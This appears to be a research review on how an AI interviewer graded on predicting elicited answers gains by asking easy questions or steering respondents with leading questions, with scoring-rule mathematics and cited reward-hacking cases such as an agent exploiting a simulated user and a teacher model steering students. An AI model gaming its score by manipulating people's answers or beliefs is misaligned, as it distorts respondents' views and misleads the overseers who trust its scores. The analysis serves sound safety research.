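# Incentive problems when an AI interviewer is graded on predicting the answers it elicits

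## How an interviewer model is graded and the ways it can score well

An interviewer model is an AI system that chooses questions for a person, the respondent, and is scored wholly or partly on how well a forecast matches that person's answers. Researchers have built or proposed similar systems for opinion polls, school assessment, market research and personal assistants. Most use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can write new questions for each respondent and estimate the likely replies. Prediction appeals to developers because it gives them a numerical score, and because a system that predicts someone well seems to have understood them. But the interviewer also influences the answers that determine its score. It can choose a question whose answer is already obvious, or word a question so that one answer is easier to give than the others.

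### The grading loop

In each round, the interviewer model picks a question based on what the respondent has said so far. Before the respondent answers, either the interviewer model or a separate predictor makes a probability forecast, which divides 100% among the possible answers, such as 70% for yes, 20% for no and 10% for unsure. After the respondent answers, a formula scores the forecast, giving a higher score the more probability it assigned to the actual answer.

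In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for them, and training repeatedly updates it to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. For an interviewer model, the actions are questions and the reward is the score. Because the update uses only the score, a question that drew out something true and a question that suggested the answer to the person get the same reinforcement if they scored the same.

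Developers also have to decide which forecasts to grade. An asked-answer score covers forecasts of replies to the interviewer's own questions, while a held-out score covers forecasts of answers to questions the interviewer neither chose nor asked.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) come close to the held-out version in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They train a predictor on past records of questions and answers, then have it choose, for each new person, the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about that person's other answers. For example, a survey might have room for only five questions when its author wants to know the answers to a thousand more. They do not use rewards from live conversations to train the choice of question. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for choosing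 questions that reduce uncertainty about whether someone has a particular skill. The essayist Gwern, in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, proposes scoring each question by how much the answer helps a language model identify the respondent from a large pool. None of these grades an interviewer purely on predicting the replies to its own questions, the arrangement most exposed to the problems below.

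Reinforcement learning needs more conversations than developers can easily get from real people, so they often use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the respondent. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has a set of hidden facts and selects which to reveal at each turn. For example, if the interviewer asks about "requirements" for a meal and the occasion is the only hidden fact that matches the question, the simulated user reveals only the occasion.

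Simulated users are steadier and more uniform than people. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) measured the variety of behaviour in conversations at 1.04 for real users and 0.73 for language models prompted with a persona and goal. Simulated users also have habits that an agent can learn to exploit during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent was rewarded for information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about a target, here the user's hidden goal. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything to add, and each time the simulated user revealed the next piece of its goal. This earned high rewards but failed in harder conversations that needed precise questions. To fix this, the researchers used a stricter simulated user during training. The agent was rewarded for learning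 facts rather than predicting replies, but an interviewer graded on prediction would face the same kind of simulated user.

### Three ways to score well

Dana is an invented respondent, a pharmacist who has worked at one hospital for eight years. If a stranger asked her today whether she wants to change jobs within the year, she would say she isn't sure. This is her baseline answer, meaning the one she gave before the interview or would have given without it. With no information about her, the predictor assigns 35% to yes, 30% to no and 35% to unsure.

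Suppose the interviewer model asks what happened the last time another employer got in touch. Dana says she went to the first meeting, liked the people, and withdrew when she heard about the night shifts. The model then asks whether she would consider the same work elsewhere without nights. The predictor gives yes an 85% probability, and she says yes. The score goes up because the model has learned something about Dana that would also help predict her answers to questions it never asks, such as whether she would take a transfer to a daytime clinic.

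An interviewer model can raise its score through easy-question selection, which means asking questions whose answers are already nearly certain. For example, the predictor can put 98% on yes before Dana answers "Would you like more pay, if everything else stayed the same?" Ten questions like that would beat the careful interview on an asked-answer score but would reveal nothing new about Dana. This can happen even though no one has misled her and the forecasts are honest. In a less obvious version, the model gets one informative answer and then spends the rest of the session asking for it again in slightly different words.

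The remaining way to score well is steering, which means changing what the respondent says or believes. Suppose the model asks Dana, "After eight years without a promotion, you must be ready to move on?" This is a leading question, because its wording suggests or presupposes an answer. The predictor puts 90% on yes, and Dana says yes. The model could equally have steered her towards staying by asking whether, with a job as secure as hers, she would be careful about leaving it. It would have got the same score, because the score rewards any answer that the interviewer can make nearly certain.

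Dana's yes could mean two different things. She may have agreed because disagreeing felt awkward, and that evening she tells her sister she still isn't sure. In that case the question changed only her reply, and the record of her view is wrong. Or the question may have made her brood about the promotion, so that she tells her sister she wants to leave and starts applying for other jobs. In that case it also changed the belief behind her reply, and may alter her career. The transcript and the asked-answer score are the same in both cases.

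The two also need different checks. If someone asks Dana a fresh, neutrally worded question after the interview, a changed reply will tend to show up because her new answer won't match the old one. The same question won't detect a changed belief, since everything she now says is consistent with it. To detect that, an evaluator needs her answer from before the interview, or answers from similar people who were never interviewed.

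Concern about steering is older than interviewer models and comes mostly from work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people online. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argued that algorithms built to maximise clicks will learn to make people "more predictable in their clicking behaviour". Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, wrote that a recommender graded on predicting clicks can either predict better or change its users until they are easier to predict. They count driving away unpredictable users as part of the second option. This resembles easy-question selection, except that the system drops people who are hard to predict instead of questions whose answers are hard to predict.

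A real question can use more than one of the three routes. "What bothers you most about your job?" would teach the model a good deal about Dana, but it would also have her spend five minutes on her grievances just before the next question.

### What it could mean to have understood someone

To call steering a failure, we need some idea of what the interviewer should have found out. There are at least three measurable ways to define this, and they can conflict.

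The simplest option is for the model to predict baseline answers, which the interview cannot have influenced. But people answer the same questions differently at different times. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared the answers that 200 people gave two weeks apart. They gave the same answer on 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 58% of personality items, and 53% of choices in economic games. Wang and colleagues separate this noise, which no interviewer can remove, from the uncertainty that further questions can reduce. The noise also makes a changed answer after the interview weak evidence that any one person was steered, because someone like Dana might have answered differently two weeks later anyway.

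A more demanding version grades the model on predicting what the person would say or do in other contexts. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and they then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas. A predictor that had read the full transcript matched their choices 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the same predictor with no information about the person and 40.7% for guessing the most common answer among the other participants. But the interviewer's follow-up questions raised the predictor's success at naming a person's self-reported personality type, with two guesses allowed, from 33% to 54%. An interview can therefore look informative by one measure and add nothing by another. Nobody had trained or graded this interviewer on prediction, so the study is not evidence about incentives.

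*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that quick, emotional responses vary less from person to person than considered ones, which makes them easier to predict, and that systems tuned to observed behaviour end up favouring them even where people would want something else on reflection. The argument is about social media feeds, but if it also holds for interviews, a model could raise its score by pressing Dana for a fast yes or no instead of giving her time to think.

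Reflection also brings out the differences between the versions of understanding, because a good interview sometimes helps people form a view they didn't have. Say the model neutrally asks Dana what would have to change for her to stay. She realises that her real complaint is the rota, and that she would gladly stay on four days a week. This looks like interference when measured against her baseline answer, but if she still agrees with it a month later, it may be the most useful thing the interview did. Krueger and colleagues allow for such cases, since they do not want to prevent changes that come about through good arguments or evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise treats changing preferences as natural, and would instead limit how far and how fast a system may shift them. Relying on the baseline also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns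 that systems which hold users to their past preferences will fit them less and less well as they and their society change.

Even careful interviewing can shift the answers people give afterwards. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) used an AI interviewer that was told not to ask leading questions and was not graded on prediction. People who discussed immigration with it before answering a standard question were still about a third of a point more favourable, on a seven-point scale, to letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. There was no such shift on tariffs. The researchers say they have "no clear answer" as to whether the reply with or without an interview is the "true" attitude. A developer who picks one of them as the target for a score is assuming an answer to that question, and should probably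 say so.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Steering may raise the score even if no model learns to do it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if the training method would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and "pursued" if the model does it.

Dana's leading question is an example of a present incentive because the loaded wording gets a higher asked-answer score than the neutral one. This is true even if the developer uses the score only for measurement, not training.

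Training on recorded answers can hide the incentive to steer respondents. In the first stage of Gwern's proposal, every answer is already recorded in a survey file, so the choice of question can't change what anyone said, and training can't reinforce steering. In a later stage, simulated people answer new questions, so the wording can affect their replies.

The clearest example of a revealed incentive comes from Krueger and colleagues' toy simulation of news recommendation. They started with a recommender that learned only from its immediate results. Without changing the performance measure, they added an outer procedure called population-based training, which runs many copies and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Accuracy then rose faster, and the simulated users' interests drifted faster and further.

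That recommender benefits from its influence only later, once tastes have changed, so training that looks one step ahead can miss the effect. An interviewer benefits from a leading question in the very next reply. Short-sighted training might therefore hide the incentive to change Dana's belief gradually over ten questions, but not the incentive to use loaded wording. Even if a model asks fair questions, this doesn't show that the incentive is hidden, because the model may have had too little training or capacity to learn to exploit it.

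The nearest published case of pursuit is in Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They trained a teacher model on simulated students, each of whom preferred either stories or hands-on activities, while a separate classifier guessed the preference from the conversation. One version of the reward rewarded the teacher when the classifier was certain, even if it was wrong. In a sample dialogue from that version, the student says it loves stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and proposes experiments, and the student then agrees that it learns best by doing things. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They attribute much of it to a second reward, for general conversation quality, which ignored the student's preference, and they saw similar behaviour in a teacher trained on that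 reward alone. The teacher also differed from an interviewer model in that it was graded on a guess about the student's type, not on forecasts of the student's answers.

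## Theory: why accuracy scores reward influence over the answer

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that honest reporting earns the best expected score, provided the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. An interviewer model breaks that condition whenever its wording affects the reply. Most of the theory on forecasters who influence outcomes covers a slightly different case, in which the published forecast itself changes the outcome, as when a forecast of a bank run leads people to withdraw their money. The simplest part of the theory needs only the scoring formula and applies directly to an interviewer.

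### The logarithmic and Brier scores

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual answer. If Dana answers yes, a predictor that gave yes a 70% probability scores ln 0.7, or −0.357, and one that gave it 10% scores −2.303. The best possible score is zero. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that developers already train large language models on this score with its sign reversed, which makes it an obvious choice for grading an interviewer.

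The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between the probability forecast for each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for the answer given and 0 for every other answer. If the forecast is 70% yes, 20% no and 10% unsure, and the person answers yes, the score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14.

To see why honesty pays under the logarithmic score, write q(i) for the true probability of answer i and p(i) for the reported one. The expected score is

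Σ q(i) ln p(i)

and the honest report, p = q, beats any other report by

Σ q(i) ln [q(i) / p(i)]

This quantity is never negative, and it equals zero only when the report matches the truth. If Dana would say yes 70% of the time and no otherwise, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.611, while one who claims 90% expects −0.765.

If the forecaster is honest, p equals q and the expected score becomes Σ q(i) ln q(i), which is minus the entropy of the answer. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely. So an honest forecaster's expected score depends only on how uncertain the answer is. The table gives some values, using Dana's chances of saying yes, no and unsure from the earlier example and splitting any remainder evenly.

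| Answer being forecast | Chances | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even two-way answer | 50/50 | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| Lopsided two-way answer | 90/10 | −0.325 | 0.180 |
| Dana, neutral question about leaving | 35/30/35 | −1.096 | 0.665 |
| Dana, leading question about leaving | 90/5/5 | −0.394 | 0.185 |
| Dana, question about more pay | 98/1/1 | −0.112 | 0.039 |

A weather forecaster can't change how uncertain the weather is, but an interviewer can choose among questions, and so among rows of the table. It scores best by choosing the row with the least entropy, and it can do this while reporting every forecast honestly.

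Switching to a different scoring formula doesn't help much. Under any strictly proper rule (one where honesty is the only best report), the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true probabilities, a known result that Oesterheld and colleagues build on. Convexity means that a yes-or-no answer with even odds has a lower expected score than the average of a certain yes and a certain no, so at least one of those two must score higher than it does. The same reasoning covers any uncertain answer with any number of options. The choice of rule can change how much an interviewer gains from a more certain answer, and perhaps which certain answer scores best, but some certain answer will always score higher than an uncertain one.

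Learning about the respondent also lowers entropy, which is why developers find prediction scores attractive. But noise in people's answers limits how much learning can improve the score. On a yes-or-no question with the General Social Survey's 80% repeat rate, a predictor that knew only the earlier answer could do no better than an 80/20 forecast, with an expected score of −0.500. More questions might show which people are likely to waver, but they can't remove all of the noise. A leading question can raise the score past that limit by making the reply steadier than the person's opinion.

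### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In performative prediction, the forecast, or the system making it, changes the outcome. The field that studies such forecasts takes its name from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). The paper's opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

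Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appears once people start using it, the model's performative risk is its average error on D(θ), the data it brought about. They then define two different ways for a model to be good:

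- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have done better on the data that this one produced. Retraining it on that data would leave it unchanged.
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, counting each rival's error on the data that the rival itself would produce.

Their example of a biased coin shows how the stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody forecast it, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is about 76.7%, because announcing it brings about exactly that chance. The optimal forecast under squared error is 90%, even though announcing it raises the chance of heads only to 80%, which makes the forecast wrong by ten percentage points. Its expected squared error is still lower,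 at 0.170 against 0.179 for the stable forecast, because it makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the lost accuracy.

Which of the two a developer should want depends on the application. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) observe that stable models can have far higher performative risk than the best available model, and they develop methods for minimising that risk directly. This is a sensible aim when the loss measures something people care about. But if the loss measures only how well a model predicts Dana's replies, minimising performative risk directly means searching for the interview that makes her easiest to predict.

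In a review whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the change in performative risk into learning, which is doing better on the data as it stands, and steering, which is moving the data to where errors are smaller. In Dana's case, all of the improvement from switching to the leading question comes from steering. If the loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, an honest forecast of her replies to the neutral question has a loss of 1.096. The 90/5/5 forecast would have a loss of 1.984 on those same replies, so the switch is a mistake when judged on learning alone. But the leading question also shifts her replies to fit the forecast, which reduces the loss by 1.590, to 0.394.

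The framework doesn't specify how a model changes the data, so the change can come from a question rather than from a published forecast, as it usually does. It assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption fits a respondent who goes along with loaded wording and then forgets about it, but it fits less well when the interview changes a belief, since Dana would start the second interview with the new belief.

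### How far an honest forecast can be from the best-scoring one

If a forecaster can influence the outcome only through the forecast, pushing the outcome can conflict with reporting the truth. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two simple forms of influence on a yes-or-no event. In the drift model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast, becoming α times the forecast plus (1 − α) times the original probability. In the reversion model, a forecast near 0 or 1 pulls the true probability back towards one half. Chan gives the example of an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home.

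Chan proves that in both models, no strictly proper rule makes it best to report the original probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Under drift, an expert exaggerates, while under reversion the expert plays down a likely event. Chan's exact solution for the quadratic rule under drift gives a best report of 80% when the original probability is 70% and α is one quarter. Adding an audit with an expected fine equal to the square of the misreport lowers the best report to about 73%, but no finite fine of this kind eliminates the misreport.

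Both models have rough counterparts among respondents. Some agree with whatever the interviewer seems to expect, and others resist being told what they think. An interviewer can't know in advance which kind it has, and Chan's numerical results make it hard to pick a rule that suits both. His one solution is to pay the expert a flat amount and rely entirely on the audit, but he doubts that anyone can apply this to software. The audit also requires some knowledge of the original probability. For Dana, that would mean knowing her baseline answer, and a developer who knew it could grade the interviewer on that instead.

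Oesterheld and colleagues instead count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability of the outcome once the forecast is public. In the coin example, 76.7% is honest by this standard but not by Chan's, which would require 70%. An interviewer that persuades Dana until she has a 90% chance of saying yes, and then forecasts 90%, is also honest by the fixed-point standard. A developer who wants Dana's baseline answer needs a standard closer to Chan's.

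Even by the more lenient standard, honest forecasts usually don't score best. Suppose a forecaster at a fixed point shades the forecast slightly towards certainty. Because a proper rule is flat at the honest report, the inaccuracy lowers the score by an amount that grows with the square of the misreport. The shift in the outcome raises the score in proportion to the misreport itself, so if the misreport is small enough, the gain is larger than the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the two effects cancel only by coincidence, so when uncertainty about how the world responds is broad and varies smoothly, the best report is almost never a fixed point (forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 aside).

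Their results depend on the number of possible answers. With two, if the influence has a known limit, a developer can design a scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as desired. But every such rule must make the stakes vary greatly across the range of probabilities. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they expect a model trained this way to predict badly where the stakes are low. With three or more answers, as in Dana's choice between yes, no and unsure, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the strength of the influence.

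To gauge the gap between reported and actual probabilities, they generated random worlds with five outcomes and computed the best report under the Brier score in 948 of them. The average straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities was 0.10. Forecasts often had a great deal of influence in these toy worlds, so the number is not an estimate for interviews.

Fixed points can also score differently. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in a town where publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability of a run. All three forecasts are honest, but under the logarithmic score 60% earns −0.673 on average, while 10% and 90% each earn −0.325. If the AI picks the fixed point with the best score, it will be indifferent between a calm town (10%) and a panicked one (90%), and will avoid 60%.

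### Why hiding the forecast doesn't remove the influence

An obvious remedy in the bank-run case is to keep the forecast secret. Most earlier work on oracles (AI systems that only make forecasts) took a similar approach, asking the oracle about imagined situations that its answer couldn't affect.

Secrecy fixes part of the problem for an interviewer. If Dana never sees the forecast and nobody uses it to decide what to ask, the forecast cannot change her reply once the model has asked its question. The ordinary theory applies again, so honest reporting is best and the misreporting that Chan and Oesterheld and colleagues describe disappears.

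But keeping the forecast secret doesn't stop the question itself from influencing the answer. If a is the question and q(a) is the probability distribution of Dana's answers to it, an honest, secret forecast has an expected logarithmic score of minus the entropy of q(a). The highest-scoring question is therefore the one that makes her answer least uncertain, whether she already had a settled opinion or the question pushed her into a reply. In practice, the wording may also give away the forecast. Dana can tell from "You must be ready to move on?" which answer the interviewer expects, even if she never sees the 90% figure.

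A steering interviewer's forecasts can therefore look excellent. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the events it gives a 90% chance happen, and an interviewer that reliably produces the answers it forecasts will be calibrated. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor can shape outcomes and still pass demanding calibration tests, so someone who sees only the records might think it had no influence. In his extreme case, the predictor passes while explaining none of the variation between people. That predictor is useless rather than manipulative, but his result means that good calibration can't rule out steering.

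### Misreporting to change what happens next

An expert can again gain from forecasting dishonestly if someone uses the forecasts to decide what to do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker wants a particular outcome and can take one of two actions. The first gives a 50% chance of that outcome and the second gives 25%. An expert forecasts the chance of the outcome under each action, the decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast, and the expert earns a logarithmic score on the forecast for that action alone.

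If the expert is honest, the decision maker picks the first action, and the expert's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. Now suppose the expert claims that the first action has only a 20% chance and tells the truth about the second. The decision maker picks the second, where the outcome is more predictable:

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.562

The expert has improved its score and halved the decision maker's chance of success. The lie doesn't lower the expert's score because nobody takes the first action, so the forecast for that action is never checked.

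Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond the logarithmic rule. With a single expert, and a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. A symmetric rule is one that doesn't depend on which outcomes are good, and developers want that property because it means they don't have to write down everyone's preferences. Hudson describes ways around the result, each with a drawback. The decision maker can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but must then sometimes take a bad one. Or the expert can choose the action and receive a reward based on how good the outcome is, but this requires a way to measure how good it is. Hudson's own proposal is zero-sum scoring, which grades each of several predictors against the others.

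A developer could have the same problem with an interviewer. Suppose the developer asks the model to forecast Dana's answer to each of two candidate questions, then has it ask the question with the less certain forecast, hoping to learn more. The true chances are 50/50 for the first question and 90/10 for the second. If the model forecasts honestly, it asks the first question and expects a score of −0.693. If it instead reports 95/5 for the first, the developer treats that answer as nearly known and chooses the second, and the model's expected score rises to −0.325. The model's forecast is honest for every question it asks, and the developer never learns that the first question was more informative.

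### Whether a trained predictor would act on the incentive

All of this would score well, but a trained model doesn't necessarily do what scores well. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives a broad reason to worry in *Predicting and Preferring*. He considers proposals to use a model trained on other people's choices to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would want. He notes that a developer can correct an inaccurate prediction by changing either the model or the world, and that training for accuracy puts no general limit on which one changes.

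To show what is wrong with the second way, Sharadin imagines a doctor whose in-house model, Happy Patient, wrongly predicts that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. The doctor shows the patient gruesome photographs and statistics on surgical deaths, and complains that the patient is ruining the model's accuracy score. Sharadin argues that no clinician may do this, and that anyone who wants to test such a predictor on patients must therefore first give some assurance that its training gives it no incentive to shape their preferences. He accepts that a prediction may shift a preference as a side effect, since simply telling people that they like something can make them like it more. He objects to shifting the preference in order to improve the accuracy score.

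In Krueger and colleagues' terms, Sharadin shows that the incentive is present, but not whether training reveals it. For many predictors it probably doesn't, because they train on answers that people have already given, as in the first stage of Gwern's proposal. Each update moves the model towards a recorded answer, and no update compares one possible future with another.

The argument depends on the data staying fixed. The incentives are harder to analyze once predictions feed back into the next round of training data. Abram Demski explored this problem in a short story about the Predict-O-Matic, a forecasting system whose makers argue over whether it will start producing self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, responded that it probably won't by default. Its model of the world may include the Predict-O-Matic, but nothing in particular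 would lead it to identify that system as itself, much as people don't learn about neurons merely by having brains. Without that link, it can't work out which forecasts would be self-fulfilling.

Evan Hubinger objected in the discussion that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent its own predicting, instead of storing the information twice. Lukas Finnveden argued that if the model's predictions affect the data later used to grade it, then with enough search, training should favour a model that finds self-fulfilling forecasts. He agreed that the model probably won't find them if it trains only on data it can't affect and its makers then freeze it.

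An example from Demski makes some of this dispute less important. He imagined a person who often asks the Predict-O-Matic what they will do and then tends to do it. At first its forecasts are ordinary. They make the person's behaviour slightly more regular, the system learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The pair drifts towards a self-fulfilling forecast even though neither searches for one. A developer who keeps retraining an interviewer on its own transcripts could cause a similar drift, even if the code contains no reward for steering. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining settles at a stable model if the data responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is suitably smooth and curved. That model is accurate about the people it has influenced, but it is not necessarily the one that influences them most.

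A predictor might also start choosing its outputs for their consequences without being rewarded for it. Self-supervised systems learn by filling in hidden parts of their data, and filling in one word well often requires guessing what the rest of the passage says. Suppose developers ask such a system to name a promising solar-cell material and then feed it papers on whatever it names. If it rates each candidate partly by how coherent the later text would be, it may pick the material with the clearest papers. That would be a mistake, because a confusing paper on a material is no evidence against having named it. A system that reasons by shortcuts might make this mistake, though one with fully consistent probabilities wouldn't. This is a weaker worry than the others because training doesn't reinforce the mistake.

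Hudson lists four ways in which influence over outcomes could arise even when developers never train for it directly:

1. The model searches over possible predictions and picks one by its expected score, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
2. Some selection process other than gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model step by step, favours influential models. Hudson's examples are population-based training and economic competition.
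3. A model trained entirely on historical data applies what it learned in a new setting, where it knows that it can affect the outcome.
4. Developers come to build powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradient-based updates at all.

The first pathway requires very little of an interviewer. Suppose a predictor has correctly learned from old surveys that loaded questions get lopsided answers. If a developer adds a few lines of code that make the system ask whichever question has the most predictable reply, it will ask loaded questions, even though nobody has trained it on a live conversation. The second pathway could work through ordinary product testing, if a company keeps whichever version of its interviewer has the highest accuracy score.

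Reinforcement learning over live conversations is more direct than any of the four. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be recast as a reinforcement learning problem, and for an interviewer that takes one line. Let π(a) be the probability that the model asks question a, and p(i | a) its forecast of answer i to that question. Its average logarithmic score is

Σ π(a) Σ q(a, i) ln p(i | a)

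where the first sum runs over questions and the second over answers, and q(a, i) is the true chance of answer i to question a. Training can raise this total by improving the forecasts, p, or by changing the questions, π. A developer who trains only the forecasts on saved transcripts uses the first route. Reinforcement learning on the asked-answer score opens the second, because it makes a question more likely whenever the score that follows is better than usual.

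Suppose the model has only two ways to ask Dana about leaving, a neutral question that scores −1.096 and a leading one that scores −0.394. If it asks the leading question with probability x, its average score is −1.096 + 0.702x. Each percentage point added to that probability raises the average by about 0.007, whatever the starting probability. The model doesn't have to represent itself, plan ahead, or understand why the wording works, so the dispute between Maxwell and Hubinger doesn't affect this result. The model only has to ask the leading question occasionally for training to reinforce it. A language model seems likely to do so, since it has read many leading questions written by people.

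By the same calculation, a penalty of more than 0.702 for each leading question would give the neutral version the higher total reward. To apply that penalty, the developer would have to recognise leading questions, including kinds that nobody has thought to list.

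## Theory: what each way of scoring questions encourages

A developer can change what the score measures so that leading questions no longer raise it, rather than adding a penalty for them. The four main objectives are the asked-answer score, information gain, and two versions of the held-out score, one using answers the respondent gives after the interview and the other using baseline answers.

### A worked example

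Suppose a hospital is opening a daytime clinic. Half of its pharmacists would accept a transfer there (type A) and half would refuse (type B). The held-out question is whether the respondent would accept, and the interviewer model can ask one question before the predictor makes its forecast. It has three to choose from:

- An obvious question: "Would you like more pay, if everything else stayed the same?" Everyone says yes.
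- A diagnostic question: "Have you ever turned down a job because of its night shifts?" The reply is yes half the time, and it matches the respondent's type 90% of the time.
- A leading question: "Nobody wants to work nights for ever, so daytime hours would suit you, wouldn't they?" Both types say yes 90% of the time. Afterwards 95% of respondents say they would accept the transfer, whatever their type and whatever they replied.

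The table gives the expected results for a predictor that knows all these odds and forecasts honestly. The scores are logarithmic, and information gain is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats). Higher is better in every column.

| Question | Asked-answer score | Information gain about original type | Held-out score after the interview | Held-out score against baseline answers |
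|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0 | 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Diagnostic | −0.693 | 0.368 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Leading | −0.325 | 0 | −0.199 | −0.693 |

The asked-answer score ranks the obvious question first and the diagnostic question last. The diagnostic question ranks last because its reply is hard to predict, but that unpredictability is also what lets the reply distinguish the two types. If the interviewer ran out of obvious questions, it would score best by asking the leading question.

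The leading question ranks first only under the held-out score taken after the interview. Once it has been asked, 95% of respondents say they would accept the transfer, so a predictor that has learned nothing about this respondent can forecast 95% yes and get an expected score of −0.199. The diagnostic question reveals something about the respondent but allows a forecast with only 90% confidence. The obvious question leaves the held-out answer as uncertain as before, so easy-question selection doesn't raise this score.

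Information gain and the baseline version both concern something settled before the interviewer spoke, so the interviewer earns nothing by changing what the respondent says later. A predictor that forecast 95% yes would have an expected score of −1.524 against baseline answers, far worse than the −0.693 it would get by forecasting 50%.

The leading question wins in the table only because its effect is strong enough to leave the held-out answer more predictable than 90/10. If only 80% of respondents said yes afterwards, it would score −0.500 and lose to the diagnostic question. Noise in people's answers lowers this threshold. Suppose respondents of each type give their usual answer to the transfer question only 80% of the time. After the diagnostic question, the predictor can then be only 74% sure, for an expected score of −0.573, and the leading question wins if it gets more than 74% of people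 to say yes.

Real questions are also much less diagnostic than the invented one. In *How do we get to know someone?*, Brockbank, Gerstenberg and colleagues asked 188 people to answer open-ended questions and rate themselves on 60 scales from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then predicted the ratings from the written answers. Its mean squared error was 815 with answers to deep personal questions and 874 with small talk, or typical misses of about 28.5 and 29.6 points. When the ratings were shuffled between people, so that the answers carried no personal information, the error was a little over 1,000, or about 32 points. Honest questioning improves predictions so little here that an interviewer could gain more by influencing the held-out answers slightly. The study itself had no interviewer choosing questions or earning a score, and it mixed the open questions and rating scales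 in random order to reduce the risk that one would systematically influence the other.

Scoring against baseline answers removes the reward for steering, but it doesn't penalise steering either. A leading question can still be informative, because people differ in how they respond to pressure. Suppose that type A respondents always say yes to the leading question and type B respondents say yes 80% of the time. The overall rate is still 90%, but a "no" now identifies a type B for certain, and the question has an information gain of 0.075 nats. If the interviewer had no better question, it would ask this one, and its score wouldn't drop if the question changed people's views.

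### Expected information gain

Information gain comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing the experiment that will teach the most. For an interviewer, the experiment is a question. Let x be the question, y a possible reply, Z the target and H the entropy. The expected information gain is

H(Z) − Σ P(y | x) H(Z | x, y)

or the uncertainty about the target before the question, minus the average uncertainty left after the reply. For the diagnostic question, H(Z) is 0.693. Either reply leaves the predictor at 90/10, with an entropy of 0.325, and the difference is 0.368.

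The same number comes out if the roles of reply and target are swapped. As *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026) notes, expected information gain equals the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much each tells you about the other. If Y stands for the reply before anyone has heard it, the gain is therefore also

H(Y | x) − H(Y | x, Z)

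The first term, the entropy of the reply, is an honest forecaster's expected asked-answer score with its sign reversed. All else equal, information gain therefore favours the unpredictable replies that the asked-answer score discourages. The second term subtracts the uncertainty about the reply that would remain if the predictor already knew the target, so the leading question gains nothing (0.325 − 0.325), and asking Dana to call a coin toss would gain nothing either (0.693 − 0.693).

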